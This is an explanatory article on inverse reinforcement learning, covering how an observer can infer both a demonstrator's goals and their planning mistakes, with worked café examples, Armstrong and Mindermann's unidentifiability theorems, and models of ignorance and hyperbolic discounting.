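# Learning how a demonstrator plans together with what they want

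## What does it mean to learn how someone plans as well as what they want?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for finding the goals that best explain the actions of a demonstrator, who may be a person or a simulated agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces IRL to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and describes its use in robotics, self-driving cars and route recommendation. Nearly all of this work assumes that demonstrators plan well, apart from some random error, but people often act on false beliefs and abandon their own plans. A smaller line of research therefore estimates how the demonstrator plans, including any faults, along with the demonstrator's goals.

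Suppose a person leaves the office every day at noon and walks two minutes to a café with poor coffee. A café five minutes away has better coffee. The person may know both and think the better coffee isn't worth the longer walk, or they may never have looked beyond the first café. Both explanations fit everything the person has done so far. But an assistant recommending a café should suggest the near one if the first explanation is true, and very likely the far one if the second is.

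### Rewards, policies and planners

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in and the actions available in each state. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action; "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier matters. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it. An MDP also has either a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, or a fixed number of steps after which the process ends. In the café case, the states are positions on the street and the actions are walking on, turning back and going in. The reward might be −1 for each minute of walking, 3 for the near café's coffee and 8 for the far café's.

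A policy is a rule saying which action the demonstrator takes in each state, or how probable each action is. "Go in at the first café" is a policy. An optimal policy collects the largest expected total reward, and the usual way to find one is to solve the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. It equals the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the possible next states s′ using the transition probabilities T as weights. Without discounting, the trip to the near café is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and the trip to the far café is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so an optimal walker carries on to the far one.

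Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe the IRL problem as a Markov decision process with the reward function removed. The observer has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a record of what the demonstrator did, and must infer the reward. Many rewards fit the same record, even if the demonstrator plans perfectly. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Rawat and Rust explain that IRL algorithms differ largely in how they choose among the candidate rewards.

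A planner turns a reward into behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) splits the MDP into a world model w (everything except the reward) and a reward function r, and treats the planner as a function D that takes both and returns a policy, π = D(w, r). One such planner solves the Bellman equation exactly. Another does the same calculation but stops after three steps. With that planner, the walker finds the near café, worth 1, prefers it to standing still, worth 0, and never evaluates the better café. Shah and colleagues simulated this sort of agent on a grid of good and bad locations, and it went straight to the nearby rewards without considering the largest one.

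The café habit could come from a perfect planner with a reward below 6 for the far café's coffee, or from a three-step planner with a reward of 8 for it. Each combination is a planner-reward pair, and estimating the planner and the reward from the same behaviour is a joint fit.

People may not have separate parts that correspond to this division between planning and wanting. Rohin Shah readily put "planning module" in scare quotes in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, goes further. He argues that human decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes, and that there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a given person would do. Joint fitting doesn't settle that question, because it assumes that some reward function reasonably summarizes what the person wants and then searches for that function.

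### Noise and systematic bias

The standard planner in IRL is Boltzmann-rational. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number β sets how reliably a person chooses the better action. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls it the rationality constant. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the choices become optimal. In the café example, the trip to the far café is worth 3 and the other trip is worth 1. At β = 0.5 the exponentials are e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the walker picks the far café with probability 4.48/6.13, or about 73%. At β = 2 the probability is about 98%.

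The formula is popular for decent reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several, including that it is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least beyond what the data require) under certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour. Shah's defence, in the interview with Filan, is more pragmatic. A usable model has to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann formula does both. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same formula by assuming that the person chooses optimally but the observer can't see part of the payoff. The choices then only look random, which would mean that the walker makes no mistakes.

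The difficulty is that each choice is drawn independently, so an error today doesn't make the same error more likely tomorrow. Mistakes should therefore scatter, and over many days the better option should be chosen more often. A systematic bias, by contrast, is a departure from optimal planning that recurs in a predictable direction, as when the three-step walker goes to the near café on the first day and again on the twentieth.

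Suppose an observer fits a Boltzmann model to twenty such lunches. If the far trip is worth more, the model never gives the near café a probability above one half, whatever β is. Twenty near visits in a row then have a probability of at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. If the two values are swapped, so that the near trip is worth 3 and the far trip 1, the same record has a probability of about 70% at β = 2. The fit will therefore choose the swapped values, and each further lunch of this kind will favour them more strongly. Fitting β as well doesn't recover the true reward, because the one-in-a-million bound holds for every β.

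Steinhardt and Evans tested a version of this on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, at a cost of 1, or waits. Finishing brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for lateness. An optimal agent without noise would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed optimality up to random noise assigned a very high probability to R being smaller than the cost of the work, meaning that Alice didn't care about the paper. When she finally did it, the model's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because only a high noise level could explain the whole sequence. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which an agent favors the present strongly enough to reverse its earlier plans. That model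 never assigned a high probability to Alice being indifferent. This is a single constructed example, but any deadline could produce the same error.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses simulated biased feedback to compare a default β of 1, a fitted β and a perfect model of the bias. It concludes that fitting β is useful but can't always capture systematically biased behaviour. In their own simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer further from the true reward than making no inference at all.

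The assumption is still in everyday use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of model outputs and a reward model learns from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training objective is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with one fixed β for everybody. But people's judgement errors are often systematic. Told that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, most people rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible. The reward model treats errors like this as preferences, and the language model then learns to repeat them. Horter and colleagues use a second language model to flag comparisons that look biased, and lower β for those. This reduces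 the effect of the bias, but a comparison with β near zero provides almost no information about the reward, so the method mostly discards evidence that could have been used by modelling the bias itself.

### Why the reward matters if behaviour is predictable

An observer who only wants to predict the café walker doesn't need to infer what the walker wants or how they plan. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, and twenty lunches are plenty to predict the twenty-first. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, note that imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the recorded ones. Other situations require stronger assumptions, and a reward function is one way to supply them. If the near café closes, the policy "go in at the first café" gives no guidance,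 but a reward over coffee and walking time still ranks the remaining options. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of uses a reward function this way. Researchers inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%.

The other reason is that imitating a person also copies their mistakes. An assistant that imitates a walker who never looked past the first corner will keep suggesting the near café, even though its coffee is poor. Christiano observes that more accurate prediction leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, an assistant needs a model of the person's errors, which tells it which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore considers modelling these errors the main task of IRL. He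 grants that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

A model can also predict behavior well while having the wrong reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict correctly on 99 days out of 100. A more faithful model with a small error could easily score lower, and choosing between the two on accuracy alone would then mean picking the wrong reward.

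### How much to assume about the planner

Methods differ in how much of the planner they fix in advance. The most restrictive assume that the planner is optimal or Boltzmann-rational and fit only the reward, or the reward and β. Evans and colleagues chose a few biases beforehand, gave each a parameter, and inferred those parameters jointly with the preferences. Other methods assume that the demonstrator's planning calculation is sound but limited, and fit either the demonstrator's beliefs about the world or the planning depth, which is the number of steps ahead that the demonstrator evaluates. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats planning depth as central to resource-bounded decision making. Shah and colleagues took the least restrictive approach and let a neural network learn the whole planner from data.

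Chan and colleagues offer a convenient map of where a bias parameter can enter. They take the Bellman equation and alter one part at a time:

| Part altered | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Soften it, with strength β | Random errors, fewer as β grows |
| Transition probabilities | Raise them to a power n and rescale | Overestimates control when n is above 1 |
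| Transition probabilities | Weight them by how good each outcome is | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and scale up losses | Loss aversion |
| Discount factor | Set it below its true value | Short-sightedness that fades in gradually |
| Number of updates | Stop after h steps | A hard limit on planning depth |

A parameter for a particular bias helps only if the observer has guessed the right bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A Boltzmann model cannot distinguish this from the opposite case, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting does no better, and may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. Fitting a reward under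 the wrong planner model is misspecification, and it happens here even though the observer tried to allow for human error.

A more flexible model of the planner makes that kind of mistake less likely, because the observer has less to guess. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proved that if the planner can be any function, even unlimited observations of behaviour don't determine the reward.

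## Can behaviour alone separate goals from planning mistakes?

Christiano made an informal version of this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table covers speech too, so it includes the person's answer to every question the observer might ask. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and thought it was still wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

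An observer with a complete table of what the demonstrator does in every situation can already predict the behaviour perfectly, so greater accuracy can't reveal which parts of it are mistakes. Christiano doubted that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He thought cognitive science might eventually answer the question, but was more likely to show that it wasn't well defined.

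Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann put the same difficulty into mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the world model and the demonstrator's policy π perfectly. Since the world is fixed, they write a planner p as a function of the reward R alone. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

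Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p ignore its input and always return π. So behaviour alone rules out no reward. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that could produce π from some reward remains possible.

A Bayesian observer runs into the same gap when working out how probable the behaviour is under a given reward:

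$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner before the observer sees any behaviour. The left-hand side can't be calculated without it, so the observer has to start with some assumption about which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nothing about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise.

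An example with two states and two actions illustrates the theorem. Each day is either dry or rainy, and the café walker chooses between a near café and a far one. The walker goes to the far café on dry days and the near café on rainy days. Suppose the far café is really better in both kinds of weather, even with the walk taken into account, and is worth 0.6 against the near café's 0.2 on a dry day and 0.3 against 0.1 on a rainy day. But the walker overestimates how unpleasant a wet walk will be, and so values the far café 0.4 too low when it rains. On rainy days the walker therefore compares −0.1 for the far café with 0.1 for the near one, and chooses the near one.

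That is the true pair, and these others produce exactly the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward when dry (near, far) | Reward in rain (near, far) | Best choices under that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates the rain (true pair) | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3 | Far when dry, far in rain |
| Makes no mistakes | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, −0.1 | Far when dry, near in rain |
| Ignores the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
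| Takes the largest immediate reward | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Far when dry, near in rain |
| Takes the smallest immediate reward | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Near when dry, far in rain |
| True planner, negated | −0.2, −0.6 | −0.1, −0.3 | Near when dry, near in rain |

The mistake-free walker is an ordinary rival explanation, in which the person really does hate wet walks that much. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner returns π whatever reward it receives, so they pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else. The third pair negates both the planner and the reward, so the planner picks the actions with the lowest reward, which are the ones the person took.

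The last row negates the true pair in the same way. For any planner p, its negative −p does with R what p would do with −R. The two minus signs therefore cancel when −p is given −R, and it behaves just as p does with R. Under this pair, the walker appears to dislike good lunches and to be very bad at avoiding them. An assistant could recommend any of the four possible lunch policies, depending on which of the six rewards it trusted.

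The opposite reward can sometimes look plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better cards. For this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and Alice reasons sensibly in both cases. Looking inside her decision procedure could show which reward she has, but that is evidence beyond behaviour, and someone would still have to know what the quantities inside it represent.

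### The cost of not knowing the reward

An assistant that can't identify the reward might at least try to limit the damage. The standard measure of damage is regret, the difference between the value that the best policy would have earned under the true reward and the value that the assistant's policy earned. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Tom Everitt and colleagues study agents that see a possibly falsified version of their reward. An unknown planner plays the same part as an unknown falsification. For any policy π that the assistant follows,

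$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The proof compares each reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best achievable value M and the worst achievable value m, and let v be the value that the assistant's policy earns under R. The policy's regret under R is M − v. Under −R, the best achievable value is −m and the policy earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. The observer can't rule out either reward, since both fit the behaviour.

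In the café example with one dry day, one rainy day and rewards from −1 to 1, the gap is widest when one café has a reward of 1 and the other −1 on each day, which gives M = 2 and m = −2. The worst possible regret is therefore 4, and no policy can guarantee a regret below 2. Tossing a coin each day guarantees an average regret of at most 2, because it falls short of the better café by half the difference between the two, which is at most 1 per day. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar case with two states, only one of which gives a reward. An agent that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, and loses half of the attainable value.

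Even after studying a person for years, an assistant would thus have no better guarantee than a coin flip. But this is the worst case over every conceivable reward, and few people would give equal weight to the possibility that the walker hates good lunches. The bound matters only if there is no good reason to exclude such rewards.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Results like this are known as No Free Lunch theorems, and they usually aren't an obstacle in practice once the observer prefers simple hypotheses. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, yet fitting a smooth one works well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to separate goals from planning mistakes.

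They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Then they show how to build the degenerate pairs from any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one:

1. Apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
2. Turn π into a planner that returns π whatever its input, and attach a reward of zero. This is the indifferent pair.
3. Alternatively, turn π into a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and attach the greedy planner. This is the greedy pair.
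4. Put a minus sign on both halves of the greedy pair to get the third degenerate pair, or on both halves of (p, R) to get the opposite reward.

Each operation needs very little code. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop over the actions that keeps the best one so far. Let c be the most that any of these constructions can add to the length of the program. Building a degenerate pair from the simplest compatible pair adds at most c, so all three degenerate pairs lie within c of the minimum. Negating a pair twice returns the original, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

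Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. A planner-goal pair that is 10 bits shorter than another is therefore about a thousand times as probable. More observations don't change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. One is to penalize running time as well as length, which would count against the greedy pair because it seems to need to compute what π would do once for every action it considers. But they point out that a planner that can read the reward's source code could recognize the reward's special form and run π just once. Bounding the complexity of one half of the pair doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has about the simplest planner. Requiring the two halves to be similarly complex excludes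 all three standard cases but allows mixtures of them, such as a walker who ignores the reward on dry days and is greedy on rainy ones.

### The part that is only argued

None of this proves that the simplest pair is wrong. The true pair could be the simplest, with the degenerate ones a few bits more complex. To conclude that favouring simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann must also claim that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the simplest one. They state this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

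One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to give the size of every such effect in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the negated greedy pair implies the same mistake at every step.

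Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about the right answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would then include facts about the judge that aren't in the demonstrator's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

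Critics of the first argument reply that human behaviour is so complex that even its shortest description must be long, and that this description might consist of a planner and a reward. If it does, every degenerate pair contains the true pair and is slightly longer. Defenders answer that a reasonable pair generates both the policy and a complete record of the person's biases. It must therefore be longer than a description of the policy alone, unless some short program can extract the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one. But this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest description of the policy is already a planner applied to a reward, describing the biases as well adds almost no length.

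Whether the conjecture is true therefore depends on how people produce their behaviour. If Christiano is right that decisions come from a tangle of interacting processes, the shortest description of that behaviour probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and the conjecture is plausible. It is probably false for simulated agents whose code contains a reward and a planner, which most experiments use as demonstrators. Even for these agents, the pair with the opposite reward would take at most c more bits to describe than the true pair.

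The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, criticised the same weak point. The version they read stated the claim as a theorem, which assumed that the person's biases added a large amount of information to the policy. One reviewer called this a strong, unjustified assumption and asked for a limit on the constant, since "among the simplest" means little if the constant is large. That reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score, and the later version states the claim as a conjecture. The same reviewer thought that the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and that the simplicity result was the real contribution. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people but included no experiments with them. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the theorems hold for any policy and need no human data.

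A separate difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a long program. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their theorems to languages in which the basic operations are short. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem. But an observer would need to know the true pair already to design a language around it, so such a language couldn't help them find the pair.

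### Why more environments don't settle it

IRL has an identification problem even when the planner is fixed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides it into two kinds. The representational kind involves rewards that differ mostly in scale and offset. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead an optimal agent to act exactly as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would, in every environment. The experimental kind arises when two rewards that differ in substance make the same policy optimal in the observed environment. A well-chosen second environment can separate them. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a small number of environments to remove this ambiguity completely.

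Something similar holds for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. In a single environment, their behaviour can't distinguish a reward r from

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where h assigns any number to each state. The change pays a bonus for arriving in a state and takes it back on leaving, so it makes no difference to the choice between actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same environment don't remove this freedom. Different environments do. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or more demonstrators with the same reward, acting in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to an added constant. Rawat and Rust cite a further result in which demonstrators with different planning horizons reveal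 both their rewards and their discount factors.

All of these results assume that the observer knows how rewards turn into actions, apart from a discount factor or a similar number. Suppose a free bus starts running to the far café on rainy days. If the walker makes no mistakes, whether they take the bus shows whether they hate wet walks or prefer the near café's coffee when it rains. If the planner can be anything, the bus only adds another line to the table of what the walker does, and the indifferent planner returns that line along with the rest. A greedy planner fits only if the reward also depends on whether the bus is running, and an observer might reasonably insist on one reward for all environments. But the negated true pair meets that requirement, because if R is the same everywhere then so is −R.

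### Does the argument prove too much?

Some critics think the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws acting on initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty, with one law that lists everything that happens, or that the initial conditions contain every event and the laws do nothing. Both explanations are as easy to construct as the degenerate planner-reward pairs, yet hardly anyone concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

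Physicists want to know what would have happened if someone had thrown a ball harder, and a law that merely lists events gives an absurd answer. So we can't quite separate physics from the assistant's problem by saying that physicists mostly want predictions, for which any accurate pair will do, while an assistant needs the reward itself.

A better answer is that a physicist can collect data that the observer of the café walker can't. A physicist can throw the ball harder and see what happens. The same laws apply to thousands of different starting conditions, so a law that only lists past events fails to predict the next throw. The observer only ever sees one planner pursuing one reward, and can't change what the walker wants to see how the same planner responds. If the observer knew what the walker wanted in some tasks, the comparison with physics would be much closer.

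People also seem to solve this problem every day. Nearly everyone would agree that letting a social security number affect the price of chocolate is a mistake, and that paying more for chocolate that tastes better isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people agree about one another's mistakes, they must share starting assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. The cultural differences that Armstrong and Mindermann cite suggest that people only partly share these assumptions.

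### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. A normative assumption favours one planner-reward pair over another that gives the same policy, so no observation of behaviour can confirm or refute it. It can be a prior over pairs or a rule for interpreting certain kinds of evidence.

Regret, in the everyday sense, may help separate goals from planning mistakes. The online essay *Normative assumptions* suggests that people infer what they want largely from what they regret, and that regretting a decision, rather than its outcome, leads them to see themselves as partly irrational. Suppose the walker comes back from the near café on a wet day and remarks that the rain was nothing and the far café would have been better. Treated only as behaviour, the remark doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward could also produce it. If the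 observer also assumes that remarks of this kind are true, the far café must have the higher reward in the rain. This rules out the hypothesis that the walker hates wet walks and the hypothesis that the walker hates good lunches. A remark on a dry day that the far café was worth the walk would rule out a planner that seeks the smallest reward.

The assumption needs limits. People express delight at presents they dislike, so taking every such remark at face value would give the wrong idea of what they want. Specifying when to believe an expression of regret requires a fairly detailed theory of people, and the more exceptions the rule has, the less a preference for simplicity helps to settle the remaining cases.

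Engineers make assumptions like this all the time, often without noticing. Clickbait is roughly content that people tend to click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. A programmer who labels examples of it to train a filter is deciding which clicks are mistakes. The clicks alone don't show which ones are mistakes, and it seems reasonable enough to rely on the programmer's judgment.

Boltzmann rationality is also a strong normative assumption. A preference for simplicity is much weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is too weak. They hope that some small set of assumptions in between will be enough to infer the rest from data. The theorems do not establish how often a practical fitting method would end up with a degenerate pair, though researchers have met the problem when training a neural network as the planner. A more cautious approach is to allow the planner only a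 few known biases, as Evans and colleagues did. This excludes planners that ignore or invert the reward, but the observer still has the more ordinary problem of finding out whether the walker misjudges the rain or hates it.

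## How are ignorance and temptation inferred together with preferences?

Evans and colleagues model a demonstrator who may make two kinds of systematic error, believing something false about the world and giving in to a temptation they had planned to resist. The observer doesn't know beforehand whether either error is present, and has to infer both the errors and the preferences from the same few actions. The setting is a small grid of streets with several places to eat.

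### Plans that reverse themselves

Temptation enters the model through hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d steps away counts for only

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

of its full value, where k sets how strongly delay matters. At k = 0 it doesn't matter at all. At k = 1 a reward loses half its value over the first step of delay, but only a sixth of what is left between the fourth step and the fifth.

This uneven decline makes people change their minds. Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. A person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because those are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them now. When the 30th day comes, they face the first choice again and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which uses an ordinary discount factor γ, can't produce this reversal, because each extra day multiplies the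 value by the same number. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof from 1955 that it is the only kind of discounting under which plans never reverse.

People may or may not foresee their own preference reversals. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh the options as it does today, while a sophisticated agent predicts its future choices correctly. Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym, where joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive agent therefore buys the membership and never uses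 it, whereas a sophisticated agent with the same rewards and the same k foresees this and doesn't join.

An observer needs a separate variable for whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, because lowering k only makes the bias milder and can't represent sophistication. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the paper from which Evans and colleagues take the two types, Rabin and O'Donoghue found that sophistication reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people take immediate rewards even earlier. Someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today.

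Formally, every agent in the model is Boltzmann-rational, with a noise parameter α that does the job of β in the earlier formula. An agent in state s, thinking about an action d steps ahead, chooses action a with probability

$$C(a;s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\, EU_{s,d}[a]}$$

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

U is the reward function, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent draws it from C(s′, d+1), so it assumes its future self will still evaluate rewards by their delay from now. The sophisticated agent draws it from C(s′, 0), which is how it will actually choose when it reaches s′. Both types set d to 0 when they act.

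### A donut on the way to the café

Suppose a donut shop worth 5 is 3 steps away, and a café worth V is 5 steps away, past the donut shop on the same street. Each place gives its whole reward on arrival, and k = 1.

At the start, the donut is worth 5/4 = 1.25 to the walker and the café is worth V/6, so the walker sets out for the café if V is above 7.5. At the door of the donut shop, the delays have shrunk to 0 and 2, so the donut is worth its full 5 and the café is worth V/3. The walker then stops for the donut if V is below 15. A naive walker therefore heads for the café and ends up with a donut only if V is between 7.5 and 15.

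When this walker imagines being at the shop door beforehand, they still use delays of 3 and 5, so the café looks better and they expect to walk past. A sophisticated walker imagines the same moment with delays of 0 and 2 and knows they will stop. If they care enough about the café, they look for a route that avoids the donut shop. Suppose there is one that takes 7 steps. From the start, the café is worth V/8 by that route, which is more than 1.25 when V is above 10. A sophisticated walker therefore takes the detour if V is between 10 and 15, and above 15 they can take the direct route without stopping at the donut shop.

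Other values of k give other ranges:

| k | Naive walker sets out for the café, then stops for a donut | Sophisticated walker takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value of V | No value of V |
| 0.5 | V from 7 to 10 | V from 9 to 10 |
| 1 | V from 7.5 to 15 | V from 10 to 15 |
| 2 | V from 7.9 to 25 | V from 10.7 to 25 |

With k = 0, the walker would set out for the café only if V were above 5 and stop only if V were below 5, so no value of V explains the change of plan unless the walker chose at random at least once. With k above 0, the same walk implies that V lies in a range that depends on k. The observer therefore has to infer V and k together.

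This assumes that the observer knows where the walker was going. Somebody who wanted the donut from the beginning would have taken the same three steps. Evans and colleagues deal with this by putting two branches of the donut chain on the map. The first, D1, is slightly closer to the start than the second, D2, which is beside the route to the vegetarian café. The walker ignores D1, follows the shortest path towards the café and then turns into D2, whereas a person who simply wanted a donut would have gone to D1.

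Evans and colleagues also give each place a second reward that arrives one step after the meal, so some foods can be more tempting than others. In the example with k = 1, if the café's whole benefit arrived a step late, the naive walker would stop for a donut whenever V was between 8.75 and 20.

### Beliefs that may be false

The inference from the ignored branch fails if the walker has never heard of D1. Evans and colleagues therefore give the agent a probability distribution p(s) over the possible states of the world, such as which shops are open. When the agent observes something, o, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

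$$p(s|o) \propto p(s)\,p(o|s)$$

Suppose a walker is 90% sure a noodle shop is open, then sees from a distance that its windows are dark. If open shops have dark windows 20% of the time and closed ones 80%, the probability that the shop is open falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the walker really wants noodles, it may still make sense to keep going. When they find the door locked, they go to the next-best place, and their route looks roundabout to anyone who knew the shop was closed.

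The agent averages the value of each action over the states it thinks possible, taking into account what it might observe along the way. It reasons correctly from evidence, so any mistaken belief comes from its initial beliefs or from misleading evidence. The model cannot represent a person who sees that a door is locked and forgets this by the next day.

Evans develops the same models in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, and points out that the mere possibility that a person's beliefs are wrong makes their preferences harder to infer. An observer has to allow for ignorance when interpreting every walk, including those of people who know the town perfectly well.

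### Working back from the walk

An agent in this model has five unknown parts, and the observer infers all of them together:

- the rewards U of the various places;
- the agent's starting belief p(s);
- its type Y, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all;
- the discount strength k;
- the noise parameter α.

The observer also needs a prior over these unknowns, which is a different thing from the agent's own starting belief. Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors on bounded intervals, so that before any observation every value within the limits is equally probable. They replace each continuous quantity with a short list of values and check every combination:

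1. Pick one combination of rewards, belief, type, k and α.
2. Solve that agent's planning problem to get the probability of each action in each situation.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the actions that the walker actually took.
4. Multiply by the prior probability of the combination.
5. After doing this for all combinations, divide each result by the total, so that they sum to 1.

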